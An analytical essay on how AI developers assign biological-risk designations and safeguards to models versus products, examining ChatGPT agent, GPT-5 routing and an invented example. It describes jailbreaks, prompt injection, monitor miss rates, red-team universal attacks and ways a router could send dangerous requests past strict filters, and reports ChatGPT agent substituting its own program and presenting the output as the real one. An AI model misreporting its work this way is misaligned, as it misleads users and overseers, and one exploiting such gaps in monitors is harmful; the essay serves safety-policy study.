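# Risk designations and safeguards assigned per AI product rather than per model

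## How capability thresholds work, and what they can be applied to

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, an AI system that browses the web, runs code and works through long tasks for its user. In the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a release, OpenAI said it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" for biological and chemical risk. Under OpenAI's safety policy, High means AI that could give a beginner meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI has promised stronger protections before it releases anything at that level.

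Developers usually write promises like this about models, but OpenAI made its decision about a launch. The difference matters because one model can be used in many products. If the dangerous ability belongs to the model, the protections should apply to every app and service that uses it. If the ability appears only when the model has a browser, a command line and time to work on its own, a decision about one launch may have the right scope, and extending the protections to ordinary chat would burden many people for little gain. OpenAI's wording does not settle which case applies. One sentence after referring to "this launch", the company says it lacks definitive evidence that "this model" could do the harm. OpenAI also describes ChatGPT agent as "a new agentic model in the same family as OpenAI o3", which was already on sale, so the two may not be the same underlying model.

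### From a threat to a set of safeguards

OpenAI's promise is an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer. He adds that the developer delays if the safeguards are not ready, which gives the promise its force. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about timing can accept the same commitment, because it requires protections when dangerous models arrive, if they ever do, and little more than some testing before then.

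Each commitment starts from a threat. Karnofsky's example is an AI model that stands in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so increases the number of people who could build one. OpenAI tracks a threat under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts a threat as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

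The developer then turns the threat into a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability that triggers the safeguards. In Karnofsky's version, a model reaches the threshold if it can interactively coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of success with a catastrophic weapon. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a "novice", someone with basic relevant training, compared with the tools available in 2021. Both thresholds are defined by uplift, meaning how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do something beyond what they could do without it.

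Developers cannot test for uplift directly, because the ideal experiment would provide laboratory equipment to two groups of determined amateurs, give the model to one group, and compare how many weapons each group made. They instead use substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless pathogen or, far more often, sets of questions about the steps where amateurs get stuck. Most of these substitutes are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but passing them does not show that a model is dangerous.

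A model's failure to show a dangerous ability in testing is meaningful evidence only if the testers tried hard to draw it out. Karnofsky points out that a model which looks safe in testing might show the ability after different prompting, further training or access to more tools. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists seven developers whose policies address this problem, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI commits to testing with the most capable system settings, the best supporting software available, and a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to hardly ever refuse requests. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI therefore aims to find the most an attacker could get out of a model, which can be much more than any single product lets an ordinary customer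 get.

After testing, OpenAI puts the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research. It also makes a recommendation on safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI says that the determination rests on judgement as well as scores. The formal decision to treat something as having reached a threshold is called a designation. A developer can also make a precautionary designation when it cannot show that the threshold has been reached but will not rule it out, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent.

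The safeguards come last, and they guard against two routes to the same harm. Someone with an ordinary account may word requests to get past the model's refusals and obtain dangerous help (a "jailbreak"). Refusal training, monitoring, account bans and limits on access are meant to prevent this. Someone may also steal the model itself. Karnofsky notes that whoever holds a copy can undo the refusal training, so his sample commitment covers both how the developer deploys the model and where the developer stores it.

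### Three company schemes

OpenAI has two capability thresholds. High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm and requires safeguards before deployment. Critical capability opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent, and requires safeguards while the model is in development. These definitions date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework.

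Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It sets an alert threshold below each CCL, a test result meant to give warning before a model reaches the CCL. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), in force from February to September 2025, required a closer assessment and a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

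Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model past the relevant threshold only with ASL-3 safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps ASL as a name for the protections on existing models. For future capability levels, the company prefers to set out what safety argument a developer must make rather than fix a list of controls in advance.

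The labels in these schemes are easy to confuse. High and CCL refer to levels of capability, while ASL-3 refers to a set of protections, so "an ASL-3 model" strictly describes the protections around the model. Anthropic used the term for models as well until October 2024. It said the change allows "more targeted application of safeguards based on specific capabilities, rather than broad model categories".

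### What a designation can attach to

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. Because refusal training changes the weights, its effects carry over to any copy, and a thief with enough skill can remove them with further training.

A reasoning setting runs the same weights with more computation per answer, through longer thinking before the reply or several parallel attempts from which the system chooses. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the weights that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. With a harness, a model that can only produce text on its own can open a web page, read it, decide what to do next, run a program and look at the error message.

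A product is a named offering to users, made of one or more models with a harness, settings, safeguards and terms of access. ChatGPT agent, for example, is a product, and it contains a model that OpenAI describes as new. A surface is a way of reaching a model, such as a chat app, an agent or an API (the programming interface other companies use to build on the model). A product may have several surfaces, and surfaces of quite different products may use the same set of weights. Staff tools are surfaces too. Anthropic, writing about threats from its own employees, warns of "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces".

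### The finding, the designation and the safeguards

People who ask whether a company "treated the agent differently from the chatbot" may be asking about any of three things. One is the capability finding, which is the result testers got with a particular model, settings and tools. This finding can differ between products because a model with tools may do things that it cannot do without them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and said it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Although the ability depends on tools and access, OpenAI applied the designation to the model, whereas in July 2025 it had referred to a launch.

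A designation is a company's decision, and it can be broader or narrower than the finding it is based on. It is broader when the company designates as a precaution, and narrower when testers find a capability that several products could bring out but the company designates only one of them.

Safeguards can also exist where there is no designation. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests and none of 13 in a newer set. The model met the alert threshold for cyberattack. The company judged that it had not reached the critical capability level (CCL), but still kept mitigations in place. It did the same for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold.

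Safeguards can also vary under a single designation. Since October 2024 Anthropic has allowed different protections for different users of a model that needs ASL-3. A version open to the general public had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break its defences. For the company's own staff and sufficiently trusted customers, access controls combined with monitoring were enough. Programmes that give vetted users a less restricted version are called trusted access. The reasoning is that a laboratory developing vaccines, for example, may need answers that the public should not get, and the company knows who is asking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) rests on a similar idea. At each stage, the company asks whether its combined protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access".

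Protection of the weights is an exception to assigning safeguards per product. A developer can screen one product heavily and another lightly, but if both run on the same weights, a thief who steals the least guarded copy gets every ability that either product could bring out. How much this matters depends on where the dangerous ability comes from. For models that speed up AI research, Google DeepMind expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows "rather than the model alone", and it counts this as a reason against the costliest security for the weights. This implies that a thief who took only the weights would miss part of what makes the model dangerous.

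### An invented example

The company, model and scores in this example are invented. Harrow, a developer, trains a model called Lantern and offers the same weights in five ways. It tests each one with 100 questions on laboratory troubleshooting and has promised stronger safeguards at a score of 60.

| Surface | What it adds to the weights | Invented score | What a designation on this surface alone would cover |
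|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Nothing but a text box | 40 | Chat conversations, though a result above 60 here would hold for the other four as well |
| Chat with browsing | Web search and page reading | 45 | Conversations with browsing switched on |
| Agent | Browser, command line, memory and a loop | 65 | Tasks that users give to Harrow's own agent |
| Parallel mode | Many attempts at once, and a step that picks the best | 62 | Questions sent in that mode |
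| API | Whatever the customer builds | 40 to 65 or more | Every outside product built on the API, and none of Harrow's own apps |

All five share Lantern's knowledge and refusal training, since both are in the weights, but they differ in what surrounds the weights. If plain chat had scored 65, Harrow could hardly claim that the agent was safe, because the agent contains everything that chat does. But the agent's score of 65 doesn't prove anything about chat.

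Suppose Harrow designates only the agent. Plain chat scored 40, so leaving it out looks defensible, but a patient user can do the harness's work by pasting web pages and error messages into the chat and carrying out each suggestion by hand. This is slow, and a beginner will do it badly, so it probably closes only part of the gap between 40 and 65. Harrow could measure how much by having people try it.

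Leaving out the API is much harder to defend. A customer can write an agent loop around Lantern, and a skilled customer may write a better one than Harrow's. The parallel mode is even easier to copy. If Lantern solves a hard question on one attempt in five, the attempts are independent, and the mode always recognises a correct answer, its chance of answering correctly with eight attempts is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. (In practice the attempts tend to fail in the same way and the picking step makes mistakes, so the gain is smaller.) A customer can get the same benefit by sending the question to the API eight times, so the mode only adds convenience. Harrow could still justify a gap if its API lacked something the agent depends on, or if it watched API customers closely enough to catch misuse, but monitoring is a safeguard and does not lower the score.

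If Harrow designates the weights instead, the decision covers all five surfaces, any surface it launches later, and any stolen copy. The drawback is that people who use plain chat then face stricter filters because of what others could do with the model.

### Sorting real cases

Real announcements rarely come with a table like Harrow's. Still, a reader can sort most of them by comparing two offerings at a time and asking which of these descriptions fits:

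- (a) identical weights with different designations;
- (b) sibling models, sold under one brand, with different designations;
- (c) one designation with different safeguards.

The evidence a developer should provide depends on how its products differ. If two products have different designations but identical weights, only the harness, the reasoning setting or the terms of access can explain the difference. The developer should be able to show that these do explain it, and that customers cannot easily add what the lower-designated product lacks. If the products run on sibling models, training may explain the difference, and each model needs its own test results. If the products have the same designation but different safeguards, their capability is not in dispute. The question is whether the product with lighter safeguards still allows the threat that led to the designation, and to answer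 it the developer has to describe who can use that product and how it monitors them.

A pair can fit two descriptions, as when sibling models have different designations and one of them also comes in a trusted-access version. Sorting the pairs also depends on what the developer chooses to publish about training, since outsiders cannot compare the weights. OpenAI describes ChatGPT agent and o3 as siblings.

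A further-trained version of a model should be treated according to how much the training changed its abilities. Strictly, any extra training changes the weights and makes the result a sibling, but under that rule a developer could avoid the harder questions about identical weights with a day of training on tone and politeness. After a round of further training, Google DeepMind compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, and repeats the full assessment only if the new version shows meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance that could upset its earlier reasoning about risk. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company says it ran the full set of weapons tests on a similar earlier version, then did limited extra testing on the final one and found no reason to start again. A finding can thus legitimately carry over between models whose weights differ. By the same logic,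 a developer that gives two closely related models different designations should be able to point to a gain in ability between them. Training in tool use is the most likely source of such a gain, because it may leave a model's chat answers much the same while making it far more effective inside a harness.

A small distilled version is an easier case. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one, so all the weights are new and the two are clearly separate but related models. A different designation may be justified, since the small model has often lost some of the large one's ability. The shared brand name is no evidence either way. OpenAI presumes that a model distilled from one below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has jumped. This presumption doesn't apply to a small model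 distilled from one that has reached High, so the developer has to test how much ability the small model kept in the domain that made the large one dangerous. A small model that is worse at poetry and general knowledge may have kept most of the large one's skill at troubleshooting laboratory work.

A product that routes requests between models cannot be classified as a single unit. For example, a chat app might send easy questions to a small, fast model and hard ones to a larger model that thinks for longer. The app is one product on one surface, but it contains two sets of weights, and the comparison has to be between those. If their designations differ, they are sibling models. The router might instead switch one set of weights between short and long reasoning settings. If the developer designates only the long setting, it has to explain why the same weights are treated differently, which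 is harder than explaining a difference between siblings.

When a designation applies to only one of the models behind a router, it can cover some messages in a conversation and not others. Its coverage changes whenever the developer retunes the router, and a user may be able to change where a question is sent by making it look harder or easier. The risk is greatest if the developer runs its strictest filters only on the designated model, because a dangerous request that the router classifies as easy would then get lighter screening. That does no harm if the small model that handles easy requests cannot help with it, but the developer can know this only by testing the small model by itself, with the longest thinking and the best harness that any of its surfaces allows.

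## ChatGPT agent, a product treated as High capability

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, having built most of it from two existing products. Deep research ran long web searches and wrote reports on what it found. Operator used websites through a remote browser, reading the screen and moving a cursor. ChatGPT agent combined these abilities and added a terminal for running code and "connectors" for reading a user's files, for example in Google Drive. It ran on a new model in the same family as the reasoning model o3.

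OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also lists the limits the company set at launch. The terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets from the internet, and ChatGPT's memory feature was off. OpenAI chose these limits mainly to reduce the risk of prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions meant to take over the agent. The limits are part of the product, not the model, so someone who ran the same weights with an unrestricted terminal would have a different and probably more capable tool.

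### How OpenAI rated Operator and deep research

In early 2025, OpenAI still used an older version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it graded each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company could release a model only if its grade, after safeguards, was Medium or lower.

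In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which ran on a model trained on top of GPT-4o. The *Operator System Card* (2025) carries over two of GPT-4o's grades to the new model, Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity. OpenAI retested only the two areas where using a computer could plausibly make a difference, and both grades stayed at Low. Operator succeeded 1% of the time on a set of biology tasks that required outside tools and suppliers. On tasks about acquiring resources and running by itself, it did well at browsing and badly at almost everything else.

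Operator sometimes performed much worse than GPT-4o, the model it came from. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, against 86% for GPT-4o. OpenAI traced failures of this kind to Operator misreading long strings of characters on the screen. A harness can therefore lower a model's performance as well as raise it, which is a reason to test the two together rather than assume that adding tools makes a model more dangerous.

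Deep research followed in February, running on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further on web browsing. OpenAI had not yet released o3, so there was no published grade to carry over. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports a full set of tests and a grade of Medium in all four categories, the first time OpenAI had graded a model Medium in cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI found that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help to novices. On persuasion, it pointed out that deep research was slow, used a lot of computation and had low usage limits, so anyone planning a mass campaign would probably prefer something cheaper. The usage limits are a feature of the product rather than the model.

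OpenAI had revised the framework and cut its categories to three by the time it released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, neither model reached High in any category, though the company repeated its "on the cusp" warning about biology. In May it replaced the GPT-4o model behind Operator with a version of o3. OpenAI (2025) said in an addendum that the new Operator "inherits" o3's ratings below High because it had minimal extra training and no native access to a coding environment or a terminal. The company also checked that Operator did worse than o3 on its biology tests. The API version of Operator stayed on GPT-4o, so for a while the product had two base models.

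OpenAI's system cards contain no written rule for rating products, but its practice was fairly consistent. When OpenAI thought a product added little to its base model, the product inherited the model's rating, and OpenAI tested whatever had been added. When further training had changed what the model could do, OpenAI tested it in full. ChatGPT agent was in the second group. It also had a terminal, and two months earlier OpenAI had cited Operator's lack of one as a reason to let Operator inherit its base model's rating.

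### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI made the designation as a precaution. It reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, that ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on them, and that several seemingly minor improvements can together push a model over the threshold.

This argument depends on o3 at least as much as on ChatGPT agent. Even a small step up from o3 could justify the designation because o3 was already close to the threshold. The same step would not have justified it if o3 had been far below. Yet o3 stayed on sale without a designation. OpenAI might answer that an imprecise threshold has to be applied somewhere, and that a new launch is the practical place because the company can have safeguards running before the first customer arrives. That is a reasonable logistical point, but it doesn't show that o3 was safe to leave out.

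The decision was expected. A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) had reported OpenAI's warning about its upcoming models, and the company said the safeguards for ChatGPT agent had taken more than a year of work.

Some press coverage overstated what OpenAI claimed in its precautionary High designation. In the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the rating means the model can give novices meaningful assistance. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff quoted in the article, said more cautiously that the company "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice, but that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". He also said that without those protections, ChatGPT agent could give advice closer to that of a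 subject expert.

### What the capability tests found

OpenAI tested the model on four sets of biology questions, in most cases using a helpful-only version, and compared the results with those of earlier models and people.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers covering five stages of making a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with browsing | None reported |
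| 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments | No higher than earlier models | Average person tested: 40%, which all the models beat |
| 108 short-answer questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Highest of the models compared | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54%. No model reached either |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that specialists rarely write down | Between the two human marks, like the other models | 80th-percentile PhD expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% |

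ChatGPT agent came out ahead only on the protocol questions. To write them, OpenAI took published laboratory procedures, introduced serious errors, described the failed result and asked how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience supplied the human scores. In April OpenAI had published a score of 43% for the helpful-only o3 with browsing, just above the median expert. By July the company had done more to stop models from finding answers online, a problem it calls contamination, and o3's score fell. Going by the figures available at each launch, OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent, which scored below the median expert, but not o3, which scored above it, so the protocol questions can't have had much influence on the decision.

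The better evidence came from an outside biosecurity organisation, SecureBio, which had eight people work with the helpful-only ChatGPT agent through the ordinary ChatGPT platform. They found it roughly level with o3, except on tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources, where it did better. They judged some of the new abilities to be particularly useful to a malicious user.

The main result comes from World-Class Biology, a very hard benchmark that experienced biologists wrote. SecureBio picked ten questions that require a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered 4 of the 10 correctly, and o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. OpenAI described this as significantly better, but ten questions is a very small sample. A model with a 15% chance on each question, o3's average, would get four or more right about one time in twenty, assuming a single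 attempt at each. Choosing questions because o3 fails them also tilts the comparison against o3. OpenAI did not say whether o3 could search the web during those ten runs. If it could not, part of the gap comes from a search tool that o3 users could switch on.

ChatGPT agent showed no gain on SecureBio's other question sets. Like o3, it answered the control questions on a virology test and failed the 15 hard ones. While SecureBio was testing two further sets, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searching, reasoning and running code and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's. The change was unplanned and its cause is unclear, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that much of the agent's advantage came from the loop around the model.

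SecureBio also tested ChatGPT agent on three tasks that required tools. It completed one in nearly every run and partly completed another. On the third, it could not get a specialist program to run, so it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real program's. Two virologists who spent about ten hours with it found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models and could handle more parts of a complicated request at once.

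OpenAI separately invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It came close to an expert's level on plain questions but did worse on tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical glitches and unfinished answers. This is an odd result for a designation that applies to an agent, since the experts gave their strongest praise to the part that most resembles a chatbot.

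The experts expected the largest uplift for graduate students and researchers from other fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. A beginner would still lack practical skill, and the model still made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. They thought the real danger was a resourceful, persistent novice. High is defined by help to novices, so this evidence better supports the view that the model was close to the threshold than that it had passed it. The ratings are also opinions, and OpenAI published no matching scores for o3.

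ChatGPT agent stayed below High in the other two categories, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To test cybersecurity, OpenAI gave it more than 100 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string. With 12 attempts at each, it did slightly better than o3 and o4-mini on college-level puzzles and slightly worse on the high-school and professional ones. None of the three models got through either of two simulated networks unaided or with hints, but all three did when given part of the solution code. On AI self-improvement, which OpenAI tests with software engineering and AI research tasks, ChatGPT agent showed no gain over earlier models.

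OpenAI reported the hacking results without web browsing, so that the models could not look up published solutions. This is a sensible way to measure skill, but browsing is one of ChatGPT agent's defining tools, and the gain in biology appeared with browsing. The hacking results are therefore better evidence about the model than about the product.

### The novice quiz study

OpenAI also ran an experiment on beginners. A vendor recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not in biology. After at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent, each contractor took two 60-minute quizzes, one on a toxin and the other on a dangerous bacterium, with 10 to 15 long-answer questions each. They took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources but no AI model, and could also use ChatGPT agent for the other. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

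| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that ChatGPT agent did not have one. The figures support that conclusion but do not rule out a smaller effect. On the toxin quiz, people with ChatGPT agent scored 5.8 points higher, and the published margins of error are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

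More importantly, the participants used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards in place. If the model refuses a question or a monitor blocks the reply, the participant gets little help, even if the model knows the answer. So the study measures how much a beginner can get from the protected product in an hour. It cannot show how much the unprotected model would help the same person, which is what the High threshold concerns. OpenAI correctly used the result as evidence that its safeguards worked. Giving participants the helpful-only model for the same quiz would have come much closer to settling whether ChatGPT agent had crossed the High threshold, but OpenAI reported no such test. The participants also had slightly less relevant background than the "novice" in OpenAI's framework, who has some basic training in the subject.

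### The safeguards, and what each one protects

OpenAI designed its protections around two threats: a novice making or obtaining a known biological threat, which is the High threshold, and an expert getting direct help with a known threat. The framework did not require OpenAI to address the second at this level, but OpenAI's advisers considered it serious. In both cases, OpenAI expected that an attacker would need to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. Much of the design depends on that assumption, because a long attack gives OpenAI time to notice.

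With help from its advisers, OpenAI sorted biological content into three classes: help with weapons, which has almost no legitimate use; detailed help with work on self-replicating agents that could be used for medicine or a weapon; and general scientific explanation.

The first safeguard is refusal training, which belongs to the model because it is built into the weights. OpenAI trained the model to refuse every request in the weapons class and never to give detailed, usable help in the dual-use class. On difficult prompts that specialists wrote to defeat its safeguards, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. On a filtered sample resembling risky real traffic, the figures were 96.9% and 90.5%.

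A two-stage monitor covers all ChatGPT agent traffic, checking user messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier decides whether an exchange concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides which class the content falls into and whether the user may see it. Recall and precision measure how well each stage works. Recall is the share of relevant material that the stage catches, and precision is the share of flagged material that is relevant.

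| Stage | Recall | Precision | What OpenAI tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 | Exchanges representative of real traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | 0.838 | 0.647 | Deliberately difficult cases |

The classifier missed about 4 in 100 biology exchanges. Roughly a quarter of what it passed on was not biology, but this does little harm because the second stage checks it again. Errors at the second stage are more serious. The reasoning monitor missed about 16 in 100 of the dangerous items, and about 35 in 100 of the items it flagged were acceptable, so some legitimate biologists would have their answers blocked. OpenAI said it had accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous items.

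The two recall figures come from tests on different material, so their product, about 80%, is not a valid overall catch rate. The reasoning monitor's test set included jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version of it, so its recall on everyday misuse is probably higher than 0.838. Its recall could be lower against someone who keeps adjusting an attack after each failure.

The monitor is part of the product, so it would protect another service running the same weights only if OpenAI connected it there too. Account bans work the same way. Automated systems and human reviewers look for people who try to use ChatGPT agent to make a biological threat, ban them, try to stop them returning under other accounts, and in extreme cases may notify the police. OpenAI tested this by running two days of its red teamers' traffic through the process, which queued every active red teamer for human review,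 and staff banned their accounts. The product also has a bug bounty and a team that fixes newly found weaknesses.

OpenAI also said it was building a trusted-access programme for work in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences. Customers in it would get a version of ChatGPT agent that answers dual-use questions in detail but still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI did not say whether this version would use the same model weights as the standard one.

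The last safeguard, security of the weights, applies only to the model. None of the other safeguards on this list would apply to a stolen helpful-only copy of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on what data can leave its systems, monitoring, and staff teams that watch for intruders and insiders, but it gave no measurements. Its framework requires security controls as well as protection against misuse, yet OpenAI did not say outright that these controls meet the framework's standard for High capability. Publishing details would help an attacker, but OpenAI could say whether the controls meet the standard without that risk.

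### What the red teams found

Sixteen specialists with PhDs relevant to biosafety tried to get past the protections before launch. They made 179 submissions, considering 110 unsafe and flagging the other 69 for review, 25 of them because the model had been too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI said it had either patched each one or decided on review that the content was allowed.

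FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all. It considered ChatGPT agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, each a single method that works across many harmful requests, over four rounds of testing. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would give the institute the updated system for retesting. Seven is a large number for a system whose safety argument depends mainly on preventing such attacks, although the institute had inside information that an ordinary attacker would lack.

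The institute started with o3, which had an earlier set of protections, and the attacks it found also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

### Praise, and how to sort the case

Nikki Teran is a technical consultant for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she commended OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card, and inviting outsiders to test the product. She wanted other developers to copy all three. She left open questions, including how well the protections would withstand jailbreaks and how OpenAI would vet people for trusted access. Others were uneasy that so much depended on the company's choice. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the newsletter Transformer's remark that humanity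 was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

Teran's praise is fair, but it leaves out the comparison with o3. ChatGPT agent matched o3 on most of the biology tests, on hacking and on AI research. If caution was right for one, it is hard to see why it was unnecessary for the other, and OpenAI has not explained what test result would have ruled out High for o3. The designation also changed OpenAI's safety argument. OpenAI argued that o3 lacked the dangerous capability, so it did not have to produce a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it argues that its protections are sufficient. For ChatGPT agent, it argued that the model might have the capability but that the safeguards would hold, which makes it much more important that a monitor misses 16 in 100 hard cases.

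OpenAI was no clearer elsewhere about whether it had designated a launch or a model. One table in the card labels o4-mini "not a High capability model in biology". In a post that appears in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, Barak called ChatGPT agent "the first model" that OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk, while Nolan called it the first product.

On the sorting test, ChatGPT agent and o3 are sibling models with different designations. OpenAI tested the new model separately, as that description requires, but did not clearly show that it was more capable than o3. The evidence is a handful of literature-search questions and expert judgement, and either training that made the new model better at research or a harness that let it do more research could explain both. OpenAI could have distinguished these explanations by running o3 inside ChatGPT agent's harness. If o3 had scored about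 as well there, the case for treating the two models differently would have been weak, and the case for attaching the designation to the harness would have been stronger.

In the planned trusted-access version, OpenAI would keep the High rating but change the filters for people it had vetted, so the same designation would come with different safeguards.

In practice, o3 and ChatGPT agent differed less than their risk designations suggest. o3 already had refusal training for high-risk biology and a reasoning monitor that could block answers. OpenAI simulated the monitor on 309 conversations that red teamers had marked unsafe and found that it missed four, though the simulation did not include attackers who change tactics after a block. ChatGPT agent added monitoring of all traffic, a finer classification of content and a public bug bounty, and OpenAI had committed to showing that its protections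 were sufficient. The following month, OpenAI extended that commitment to the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking, which it treated as High on the same precautionary grounds in its *GPT-5* card.

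## GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reasoning settings treated separately

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. In ChatGPT, the single name covered several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, which answers most questions, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which can work through a long internal chain of thought before it replies. A router chooses between them based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools and the user's explicit requests, so typing "think hard about this" can bring in the reasoning model. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as how often users switch models by hand. When users reach their usage limit, smaller versions of the two models take over.

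OpenAI put the High designation for biology and chemistry on gpt-5-thinking. Its real-time monitoring covered a slightly different set of models.

| Model | What it is | Predecessor | Named as High? | Named in the monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Fast model | GPT-4o | No | No |
| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning model | o3 | Yes | Yes, all traffic |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking with parallel computation | o3 Pro | Yes | Yes, all traffic |
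| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Smaller reasoning model | o4-mini | No | Yes, all traffic |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest reasoning model, for developers using the API | GPT-4.1-nano | No | No |

OpenAI did not designate the mini model High, but still trained it on the same biology rules, screened all its traffic, and scanned its users' conversations for people to ban. OpenAI did not explain why, but a practical reason to do so is that ChatGPT moves people from gpt-5-thinking to the mini model when they reach their usage limit. If the mini model were not monitored, anyone could continue a conversation unscreened by using up their allowance.

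The mini model is also not reliably weaker. It did noticeably better than gpt-5-thinking on simulated computer networks, and OpenAI thinks this is because the mini model tends to work longer on each attempt. On a hard set of health conversations it scored 40.3%, below gpt-5-thinking's 46.2% but above gpt-5-main's 25.5%.

OpenAI also gave no reason for leaving out gpt-5-main. One possible reason is that it scored far below both related reasoning models on health tests. Another is that it succeeded GPT-4o, and Operator, which ran on a model built from GPT-4o, had done badly on biology tests in January. Neither result is good evidence of how well gpt-5-main would troubleshoot laboratory work, and OpenAI's commentary on its biology tests does not discuss the model. Leaving out nano is easier to justify, because without web access it correctly answered 11% of a set of short factual questions,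 compared with 55% for gpt-5-thinking. However, a developer could give it a search tool.

All the GPT-5 models received a new kind of safety training, which OpenAI calls safe completions. Earlier models learned to judge a request, then help fully or refuse. This training instead rewards the model for keeping its answer safe, so it can answer a question with both medical and military uses in general terms, without the details. When the router sends a biology question to gpt-5-main, that model therefore still has some protection in its weights.

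Under the sorting test, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking are sibling models with different designations. OpenAI said it planned to merge them into a single model in the near future. If it did, the fast and slow answers would come from the same weights, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to treat two settings of one model differently.

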